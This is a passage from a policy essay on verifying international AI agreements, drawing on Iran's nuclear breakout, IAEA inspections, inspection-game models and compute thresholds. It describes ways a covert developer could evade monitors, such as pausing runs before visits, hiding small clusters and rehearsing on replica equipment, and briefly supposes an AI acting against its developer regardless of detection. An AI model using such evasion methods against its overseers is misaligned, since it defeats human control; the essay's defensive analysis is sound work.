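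Meanwhile Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, put its breakout time at zero because it already had enough 60% uranium to make a nuclear explosive. They estimated that enriching this uranium to weapons grade would take a few weeks. By May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon in "probably less than one week", according to Just Security. Analysts largely agreed on that number but disagreed about whether Iran intended to build a weapon and how long the rest of the work would take.

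### The strikes and their aftermath

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined the bombing on June 22.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and they ended the inspections. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the day the bombing began Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten weapons. Inspectors have not seen it since. Iran agreed in September 2025 on procedures for letting them back, then cancelled the arrangement in November. In February 2026 the IAEA had to rely on commercial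 satellite images, which showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium.

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the two sides agreed to a truce in April. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by Mahoning Matters in May 2026, reports that before June 2025 US agencies thought Iran could make the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would take nine months to a year, and two months of renewed war did not change that estimate. These figures cover the whole weapon, so they are not comparable with the 12-month breakout time under the agreement.

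A June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The IAEA expected to inspect the enrichment sites, but Iran said inspectors could come only after a final deal. In November, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

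By then the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

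The strikes on Iran probably lengthened its breakout time, but they also made it much harder to estimate. Nobody outside Iran can now calculate it with any confidence, because inspectors cannot check the number of working centrifuges or the amount and enrichment of the uranium. Iran Watch's estimates of the time needed to make the fuel for five weapons range from less than a month, if Iran can recover its stockpile and some centrifuges, to several years, if it can recover little of either.

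### What the extra time was worth

The limits and inspections worked as intended while they were in force. They kept Iran about a year from having enough uranium for a bomb, and when Iran began to exceed the limits, the breaches were public knowledge. Governments then had six years before the strikes, but they could not agree on how to respond.

The risk of detection did not stop the breaches either, because Iran was not trying to hide them. It wanted the other parties to notice and restore the sanctions relief. The threat of American sanctions also had little force, since the United States had already reimposed them and Iran had lost much of what it had gained by complying.

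It is harder to say what would have happened if the United States had stayed in the agreement. The cap on centrifuges lasted only ten years, so it would be expiring about now, and Iran might then have expanded its program legally. A short breakout time also doesn't prove that a state will build a weapon. Iran spent years within a few months, and later within weeks, of having enough material for one, but no one has shown that it built one.

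Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, considers what this means for AI in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. Brundage likes the idea of an international agency that would inspect the largest data centers and audit the systems inside them. He thinks compute would be easier to monitor than nuclear material, because advanced chipmaking depends heavily on TSMC and its machine supplier ASML, whereas nine countries already have nuclear weapons. But he points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway. A trusted inspectorate may be necessary, but it cannot decide what to do about a state that refuses to follow the rules.

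Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment but could not see whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether they had. For AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centers but not the thousandth largest. They might also miss a company switching off an important safety feature because it was slowing down automated AI research.

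A change like that could take hours, minutes or even seconds, so Brundage thinks some AI breakout times could be far too short for a process like the one designed for Iran. He also says the most dangerous activities may take months. The shorter times are for making one crucial change to an existing system, which is closer to the position of a state with a full stock of 60% enriched uranium than to that of a state starting from ore. He hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help monitor this final stage, but says nobody yet knows for which risks this would work.

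## How likely must detection be to deter?

How likely detection must be to deter cheating depends on what the cheat stands to win and lose. A tax office might keep most plumbers honest by auditing a few percent of returns. Iran announced its breaches to inspectors in advance, so detection was certain, but this did not deter it.

### The deterrence condition

A government that is thinking of cheating has three outcomes to consider. Complying is worth C to it. Cheating and getting away with it is worth T, for temptation. Cheating and being caught in time for its rivals to respond is worth P, for punishment. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating is worth on average

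pP + (1 − p)T

The government has no reason to cheat if this is no more than C. Solving for p gives the deterrence condition:

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

T − C is what the state gains by getting away with cheating. T − P is that gain plus what it loses if caught. If the gain and the loss are equal, detection has to be at least 50% likely. If the gain is three times the loss, it has to be at least 75% likely. Inspectors who achieve the 90% that the IAEA aims for would deter any state whose gain is less than nine times its loss. In the imaginary plutonium store, surprise visits gave a 24–49% chance of timely discovery. The low end of that range would deter the state only if its gain were less than about a third of its loss.

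Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker detection, but only if complying is better than being caught. As the payoff from complying (C) falls toward the payoff from being caught (P), the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises toward 100%. If C falls below P, no inspection system can deter cheating. Iran was close to this point after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018.

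Much of the work on AI verification is about the probability of detection (p) and does not specify what follows detection (P). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, ends its analysis at detection and lists the omission of a response among its limitations. An agreement can also reduce the payoff from cheating (T). *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning an AI race. By this measure, an agreement that makes it hard to build a large lead is more stable because a defector has less to gain.

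A state that cheats will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the p in the condition is roughly the detection probability for that route, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. If inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden training runs at declared sites but only 20% of covert projects, p is about 20%. This is a simplification, because the route with the lowest detection probability may also be the most expensive, and a state could spread smaller violations over several routes.

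### Random visits

Inspectors also have to decide when to look, and a cheat will try to guess when that will be. Mathematicians study this contest as an inspection game, in which one player may deliberately break a rule and the other checks for violations. Some of the earliest examples, from the 1960s, concerned a ban on nuclear tests. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces the other side to obey. *Applications of inspection games* (Avenhaus, 2004) adds a second aim, which is to detect any remaining violation as surely and as soon as possible. The two aims can require very different amounts of inspection.

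In *Timely inspection and deterrence*, Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001) analyzed a game with a critical time, after which detection is too late. In nuclear safeguards this would be the conversion time. The year is divided into periods of that length, and the inspector makes a fixed number of visits. The state may cheat once, at the start of any period, and the inspector must visit at the end of that period to catch it in time. If inspectors raise no false alarms, their best plan is to spread the visits at random so that every period is equally likely to get one. The chance of timely detection is then the share of periods with a visit, multiplied by the chance that a visit reveals the violation. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when this probability exceeds the threshold in the deterrence condition.

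In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) apply the result to a night watchman. His shift lasts 12 hours and a burglary takes 15 minutes, so there are 48 periods. If a burglar loses three times as much by being caught as he would gain from a successful burglary, the required probability of detection is 25%, so the watchman has to make 12 rounds, or one an hour on average. If he had only an even chance of noticing a burglary on his rounds, he would need to make 24.

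Inspectors can schedule a given number of inspections without knowing how much a state stands to gain or lose by cheating, so they don't have to agree on how badly it wants to cheat. They do need to know this to decide how many inspections to make, which makes the budget harder to settle.

Some violations have no critical time, because the benefit grows for as long as they go undetected. A hidden AI project that gains a little on its rivals every month is probably closer to this case. Suppose inspectors visit once during the year and do a thorough check at the end that finds any violation. If the state knows the visit is on July 1, it can start cheating on January 1 or July 2 and go undetected for about six months either way. If the visit is random and the state can't tell when it happens, the average falls to 4.4 months, according to Avenhaus and Krieger's formula. Cheating then leaves the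 state worse off if the penalty outweighs 4.4 months of the benefit.

This advantage disappears if the state can see the inspectors arrive, because it can wait for the visit and start cheating the next day. The inspectors then do best by coming halfway through the year, which again gives six months. Random timing is therefore more valuable for remote checks that the state cannot observe than for inspections in person.

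Inspectors can also deter more cheating by publicly committing to a random schedule, announcing the odds of an inspection but not the dates. In the model in *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016), the other side then complies as long as inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes cheat. Once it knows that the last inspection is over, it no longer risks being caught, so an inspectorate should avoid revealing that it has no visits left.

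### False alarms

More inspections don't always deter cheating better, because each one may lead to a false accusation. A state that complies still has to undergo every inspection and deal with any false accusations, which lowers C, the value of complying.

In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, a state gains 19 units from a successful violation, loses 19 if caught, and loses 1 from a false alarm. Inspectors miss one violation in 16 and raise a false alarm in a quarter of inspections when there is no violation. If the year has 50 periods, their formula requires 33 inspections to deter cheating, compared with 27 if there were no false alarms. If the year has 120 periods, no number of inspections will deter it. About 101 would be needed to make cheating risky enough, but with more than 66, the state expects to lose more from false alarms by complying than it would by cheating at once, even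 if it were certain to be inspected.

A false alarm rate of 25% is extreme. At the IAEA's design limit of 5%, the same problem would appear only after more than 330 inspections. But the example assumes that a false accusation does one-nineteenth as much damage as a true one. It could do far more than that between two governments that already suspect each other of racing to superintelligence.

### A model of an AI pause

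In November 2026, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published *Agreements Have a Clock*, a game-theoretic model of an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. Its main example is the pause in Plan A. One country is six months ahead of the other. Both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research.

The leader first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or to advance in secret. If one country cheats and the other finds out within the response window, the other can restart its program, and the two are back in a race. If the other country finds out too late or not at all, the cheating country gets its prize.

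To calculate the payoffs, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth 4, which the two share equally unless one gets away with cheating. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
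|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival does not respond in time | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

C is therefore 2.5 and T is 3.2. The game has no sanctions or military strikes, so the only punishment is the race that the agreement was supposed to avoid, and P is 1.0. The threat to restart the race is believable here because racing (1.0) is better than watching the rival advance (0.6), though it wouldn't be under all plausible numbers. The deterrence condition gives a minimum detection probability of 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32%.

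Detection doesn't happen on a schedule in this game. Findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of going w months without one is e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader, so w is 12. This window shrinks later as computing power grows. To reach 32%, m has to be at least 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, more than twice as long as the window, so the monitoring will usually detect cheating too late but still deter it.

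Monitoring also has an upper limit, because neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than it gains from the agreement. A pause is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0, so each country gains 1.5 by cooperating. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 times m, the number of findings per month, so the most either country will accept is 1.5 divided by 27, or 0.056 findings per month. The agreement is possible because the lower limit, 0.032, is less than 0.056. Monitoring at the lower limit still costs each country 0.86, more than half of what it gains. If monitoring cost twice as much, the upper limit would fall to 0.028, below the lower limit, and there would be no agreement.

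### Deterring a cheat and stopping one

If the chance of detection is just high enough to deter cheating, a state that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if it makes compliance the inspected state's best strategy, and efficient if it does so at the lowest cost. A system that misses about two in three violations can therefore meet both definitions.

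A government might reasonably want better odds than that. Gan gives the monitoring rate needed to keep a cheat's chance of success below any level p as ln(1/p) divided by the length of the window. For a 5% chance of success, which corresponds to the top of the IAEA's 90–95% detection goal, the countries would need 0.25 findings per month. This is almost eight times what deterrence requires and four and a half times what they are willing to pay for. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country 6.7, while the agreement it protects is worth 1.5.

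At the highest affordable rate of findings, a cheat still succeeds 51% of the time. Reducing that to 50% would take 0.058 findings per month, which is unaffordable. To reduce it to 5%, either the price of monitoring would have to fall by 78% or, at the current highest affordable rate, the response window would have to be about four and a half years long.

If a state is sure to be deterred under the looser standard, its 68% chance of cheating successfully doesn't matter, because it will never try. But if there is a 10% chance that it will cheat regardless, because it has misjudged the risk or values the gains from cheating more than anyone realized, the chance of a successful violation is nearly 7%. Under the stricter standard, which allows a cheating state only a 5% chance of success, it would be 0.5%.

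The difference is greatest for assurance. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the follower has just started cheating, and 12 months pass without a finding. With the minimum monitoring, the leader should still put the chance at about 15%, because cheating would probably have gone undetected. With monitoring at the 5% standard, the chance should fall to about 1%. A government that relies on the minimum monitoring is trusting its theory of what its rival wants, since the monitoring provides very little evidence. If fear of a rival's cheating is a reason to cheat, as Scher and colleagues assume, assurance could matter as much as deterrence.

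### How far to trust the 32 percent

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The 32% therefore illustrates the calculation and isn't an estimate for the United States and China. It is also quite sensitive to the inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 12-month window. Gan works out the case of unequal control, and the other rows apply the same formulas to different numbers.

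| Assumption | Detection probability needed to deter | Highest probability both countries would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 32% | 49% |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 43% | 46% |
| Getting away with cheating is worth 4.0, not 3.2 | 50% | 49% |
| The response to cheating is weak, so P is 2.0, not 1.0 | 58% | 49% |
| Both governments see no risk of catastrophe | 70% | 23% |

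Raising the prize for cheating by a quarter is enough to make the agreement fail. If the prize were permanent dominance, T could be so large that only near-certain detection would deter cheating.

The last row may be the most relevant to current politics. Much of the value of a pause in this game comes from avoiding a catastrophe, so a government that doesn't expect one has less to gain from the pause and more to gain from cheating. Using the risks from a full simulation of the race, Gan similarly finds that when racing carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the agreement is possible at the baseline price of monitoring for only about the first three days of the pause. The two governments would have to agree to some extent about the danger of AI before inspections could sustain the agreement.

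Nuclear inspectors faced the problem of unknown payoffs long ago. Avenhaus and Krieger say that in many applications the payoffs can be estimated only very roughly or not at all. Setting a target detection probability for a state requires an assumption about its gains and losses, and the same target cannot be right for several states with different incentives. When IAEA administrators tried to set a target, the American statistician Carl Bennett said they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

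Even a small misjudgment of the risk of being caught could undo deterrence in Gan's baseline. A government that put that risk at 25% instead of the true 32% would value cheating at 2.65 and complying at 2.5, so it would cheat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes that governments would usually recognize a weak verification system as weak, because experts examine such systems so closely. They might be worse at recognizing a strong one, because part of its strength would come from spies and intercepted messages, which the other side keeps secret so that these sources keep working. A government that wants to deter cheating may have to reveal some of what it can detect, and lose some of its ability to detect it as a result.

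The game also assumes that each government is a single actor that cares only about average outcomes. A cautious leader would be deterred by lower odds of detection than the formula requires, and a leader who expects to lose power anyway might ignore much higher ones. Gan doesn't model the relationship between governments and their AI companies. A company or military agency that started a covert project on its own authority would have its own values for C, T and P. If it expected a large reward for success and left its government to bear the penalty for failure, a penalty that deterred the government might not deter the people running the project.

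Finally, the game allows each country only one attempt, and being caught ends the agreement. Real agreements often survive violations. If a state could apologize, close the site and try again, with a 32% risk of being caught each time, it would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Repetition can also strengthen deterrence, as Gan notes, because countries that expect to renew an agreement for many years have more future cooperation to lose. But this works only if a violation puts that cooperation at risk. A rival that wants to save the agreement after a first violation would need to monitor the offender more closely to make a second attempt less tempting.

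## What would count as a significant quantity and a breakout time for AI?

Breakout time for AI can be calculated much as it is for Iran. Chips take the place of centrifuges and FLOP take the place of separative work, so the length of a forbidden training run in days is the compute it needs divided by the compute the chips deliver each day. It is harder to choose how much compute should count as a significant quantity. The IAEA could start from the critical mass, which physics determines, but nobody has found an equivalent for AI.

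### How much compute is too much?

*How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in four proposals: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. By comparison, critics of the IAEA's significant quantities want to cut them to about an eighth.

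| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval, monitoring or a license for training above | Monitoring or a license for hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s |

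Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold for their ban because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

A ban threshold of 10^27 FLOP now looks too high for anyone who worries about systems only somewhat better than today's. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for regulating large developers since June, because 10^26 could miss some capable models.

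The hardware limits, by contrast, are meant to make any unmonitored cluster too slow to matter. If chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But 60 clusters of that size could do it together in a month if their owner found a way to train one model across all of them. The limits therefore protect an agreement only if inspectors would notice many small clusters under common control.

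### How long would a forbidden run take?

An H100 can perform about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. At 40% utilization, 10,000 of them deliver about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach each limit.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
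| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These times resemble the IAEA's conversion times, because they assume the chips are running and the code and data are ready. A state starting a covert project would also have to gather the chips, prepare a building and connect the power, so its breakout time would be longer. At a declared site all of this is already in place, so breakout time could be as short as the run.

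How often inspectors must check depends on which of these runs they are trying to catch. Suppose they need three months to confirm a suspicion and organize a response. Heinonen expected environmental sampling and follow-up alone to take at least that long in Iran. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips lasts 290 days, so inspectors could check every six months and still have three months left before it ends.

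A run of 10^24 FLOP on the same chips takes three days. If inspectors had a one-in-thirty chance of visiting on any given day, as in the imaginary plutonium store, they would have only a 10% chance of arriving before the run finished. If they did arrive in time, they would have a day or two to stop it. With 100,000 chips the run takes seven hours, whereas turning even plutonium metal into bomb parts takes at least a week. Inspectors cannot enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP at a large data center through visits, so they would need instruments that monitor the chips continuously and raise an alarm within hours.

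A developer can also save a half-finished model, stop the run before a scheduled visit, and resume it afterwards. Inspectors would therefore need reliable records of what the chips did between visits.

### Why the amount keeps shrinking

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful for making a bomb in 2040 as it was in 1977, but developers keep finding ways to get the same AI capability from less compute. A compute threshold that is adequate when an agreement is signed may therefore soon be too high.

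In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI) to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then compared models within families of Meta's Llama models that share a training method but differ in size, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds by itself. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms, a category that includes better data.

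The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain. Two Llama families implied four- or fivefold gains and a third implied twentyfold, but Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third result. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got about ninefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects some lower estimates. One study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. Another estimated a 3.2-fold gain from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for better hardware.

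The next table applies these rates to a model that takes 10,000 chips 290 days to train today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Training time after one year | Training time after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 108 days | 40 days |
| 3.2-fold | 90 days | 28 days |
| 6-fold | 48 days | 8 days |
| 9-fold | 32 days | 4 days |
| 50-fold | 6 days | 3 hours |

At the sixfold rate, inspectors who need three months to confirm and respond would have enough time this year but too little next year, even if they caught the run on its first day. In about two years and seven months, a developer would need only 10^24 FLOP to do what takes 10^26 today.

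A small covert project might not get the full benefit of algorithmic improvements. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many of these improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson's hypothetical example is a technique that improves efficiency by only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. Ho and colleagues also warn that the rate of improvement may depend on scale, and say they had too little data to check.

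The terms of an agreement also affect the rate of algorithmic progress. The MIRI draft restricts algorithmic research as well as compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If algorithmic progress slowed to a tenth of its present rate, the yearly gain would be about 1.2-fold instead of sixfold, and the 290-day run would still take about 240 days a year later. The guess might not hold if AI systems took over the research.

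The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the opposite policy of making all AI research public, so a covert project could use every improvement that legal developers made. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A's openness is safe only while every cluster large enough to exploit the published algorithms is monitored, and backslashN suspects that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or already are.

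Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had described only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have taken more compute. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that better methods have since cut the compute needed to match it to about a third of that. A state would then still need 10^26 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips 290 days. This would make the disclosure less alarming for this year's agreements, but the compute needed would keep falling.

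An agreement can lower its thresholds to keep up, and Scher and colleagues provide for this. But *How to Catch a GPU* points out that more people are able to violate a lower threshold, which makes enforcement more expensive. Inspectors also have to search for smaller sites, which are harder to find.

### Setting a limit on the model instead

One way around the problem is to limit what a model can do instead of the compute used to train it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large amount of text. A company would pass each limit only after it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Better algorithms lower the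 loss just as more compute does, so the limit would not need adjusting each time algorithms improved.

But the measure leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The omission is large, since that gap equals about 16 months of frontier progress on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

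Another drawback of loss is that measuring it requires testing the model. Inspectors could do this at a declared site, but for a covert project they can only estimate the size of the cluster and how long it has been running.

### Gains that need little training compute

A state that already has a good model has done most of the training needed for a more capable one, just as Iran, with its 60% enriched uranium, has done most of the enrichment needed for a weapon. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, meaning any further training of an existing model. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach this limit in seven hours, and even 16 unmonitored chips could reach it in six months.

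A developer can also improve a model's performance without further training by using more compute each time it runs. Reasoning models such as o3 work through a problem at length before answering. Training compute and run-time compute are partly interchangeable, so a state that stopped its training run just below the limit could recover some of the lost capability by running the model longer on each problem. A treaty that counted only training FLOP would not account for this. Inspectors could still look for the chips, because running many copies of a large model at length takes a lot of them.

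Research on algorithms can need even less compute. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. This is below every limit in the four proposals, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. A state could do much of its research this way and shorten its eventual training run before doing anything that a compute limit forbids.

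A secret research program could not rely on small experiments alone. According to practitioners, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales, so researchers have to test the promising ones with much more compute. These larger tests give inspectors a better chance of noticing the program before its final training run.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit research directly. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute among uses, and independent auditors would check the figures. Research to improve capabilities could take no more than 15% of the compute, compared with 64% in their example of a company without the cap.

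Someone would have to define what counts as research of this kind. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count some harmless work rather than miss anything important, since companies would relabel their projects to escape the limit. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for slowing a large company, but the evidence from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a covert project could learn a lot from experiments small enough to be excluded.

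### Copying and theft

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inspector who counts plutonium can discover that some is missing, but an inventory of models would not reveal a theft, because copying a model leaves the original in place.

Stealing a model gives the thief its capabilities with no training time. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and many more to run it at the scale of a large workforce, so limits on hidden chips still help somewhat. The thief's gain also depends on the agreement. A stolen model gradually becomes obsolete under Plan A but keeps its value under the MIRI draft, and the thief can improve it further in secret.

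Copying also limits what a response can achieve. Bombing an enrichment plant sets a state back by the time it takes to rebuild, and inspectors can at least try to account for the uranium. But destroying a data center after a training run has finished leaves any copies of the model stored elsewhere. A state could store a copy for years and run it once it had enough chips.

### Which of the IAEA's methods carry over?

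Chips are easier to track than models, and much of what the IAEA does is count physical things. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools and considered how technically difficult each would be, whether it would require international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready.

Krawec rates a database of public information as the most feasible tool. The IAEA's version searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media, and takes in new items twice a day for analysts to check. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible.

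An itemized list of the hardware in each data center, like the inventories that nuclear plants submit, gets a low rating because it would require an international body with the power to demand it. This is discouraging for timely detection because, without a trusted count of the chips, inspectors cannot estimate how quickly a state could complete a forbidden run.

### When is an AI breakout complete?

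Breakout time ends when a cheating state obtains what the agreement was meant to deny it. For AI, that could be a finished training run, a dangerous capability, or an advantage the state can use.

Breakout time is easiest to calculate when it ends with a finished training run, because inspectors need to know only the size of the cluster and the compute limit. But a run that crosses the limit may produce a harmless model, and a state may get a dangerous model without a forbidden run, by stealing one or by post-training a model it already has.

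A dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks, is closer to what governments fear. But nobody can calculate when a hidden project will reach it. The people running the project may find out only when they test the model.

A usable advantage would tempt a state to cheat. To gain one, the state has to test the model, find enough chips to run it, and turn its work into weapons, money or better AI. If breakout time is measured until the state has that advantage, these steps could add months to it, so detection looks more likely to be timely.

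Counting those months is a problem because responding gets much harder once the run is over. During the run, cutting the power leaves the state with a half-trained model. Afterwards, other governments have to find every copy of the finished model or stop the state from using it.

Inspectors should therefore plan to detect a violation before the training run finishes, with enough time left to stop it. Governments would still have to decide which capabilities are dangerous in order to set the compute limit, and lower that limit as algorithms improve. The months between the end of a run and a usable advantage should serve as a reserve in case inspectors are late. If a state starts from a stolen model, there may be no long training run to detect, and other governments would have only this reserve in which to act.

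## Monitoring declared data centers: revealing cheating instead of blocking it

Preventing violations at a declared data center would require hardware that blocks forbidden work, and a single flaw in it could allow an entire forbidden training run. Timely detection can tolerate equipment that lets such a run start, as long as the equipment produces a record that the owner cannot secretly alter and inspectors check enough of that record to detect the run before it ends.

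### A cheat that fears being caught

Cryptographers face a similar problem when people who distrust each other want to calculate something together, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their inputs. Designers of methods for doing this used to plan for one of two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" opponent follows the rules but learns what it can from the messages, while a "malicious" one will break the rules in any way it can. Most methods that were secure against malicious opponents were too slow to use.

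In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, which is willing to break any rule but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many commercial, political and diplomatic settings, where cheats who are caught lose their reputation.

The deterrence factor measures a method's security as the minimum probability that it catches an attempt to cheat. Suppose one party prepares ten scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens nine at random to check them and uses the tenth. A cheat who rigs one copy escapes detection only if the other party leaves that copy unopened, so the deterrence factor is 90%. With two copies it is 50%. The simplest version takes only about twice the work of a semi-honest method, which is secure only if both parties follow the protocol. A cheat who isn't caught may learn the other party's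 secrets.

In ordinary computer security, the defender has to close every gap because an attacker needs only one. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that a covert adversary reverses this burden. An owner that has agreed to monitoring has to hide its cheating every day, and it fails if inspectors notice once. Weak checks can therefore add up. A check with a 5% chance of exposing a forbidden run on any given day has a 77% chance of exposing it within 29 days, and two such independent checks have a 95% chance.

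The reversal holds only if the deterrence condition is met, so that the cheat would lose more from discovery than it hoped to gain. It also requires the daily risks to be independent, which they may not be. Cankaya (2026) points out in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that a state could rehearse on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only methods that had worked reliably. A commenter on the draft adds that an AI system acting against its developer's wishes might not care about being caught.

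### Equipment that shows tampering

Tamper-proof equipment keeps working correctly whatever its owner does to it, while tamper-evident equipment may fail, but the interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find.

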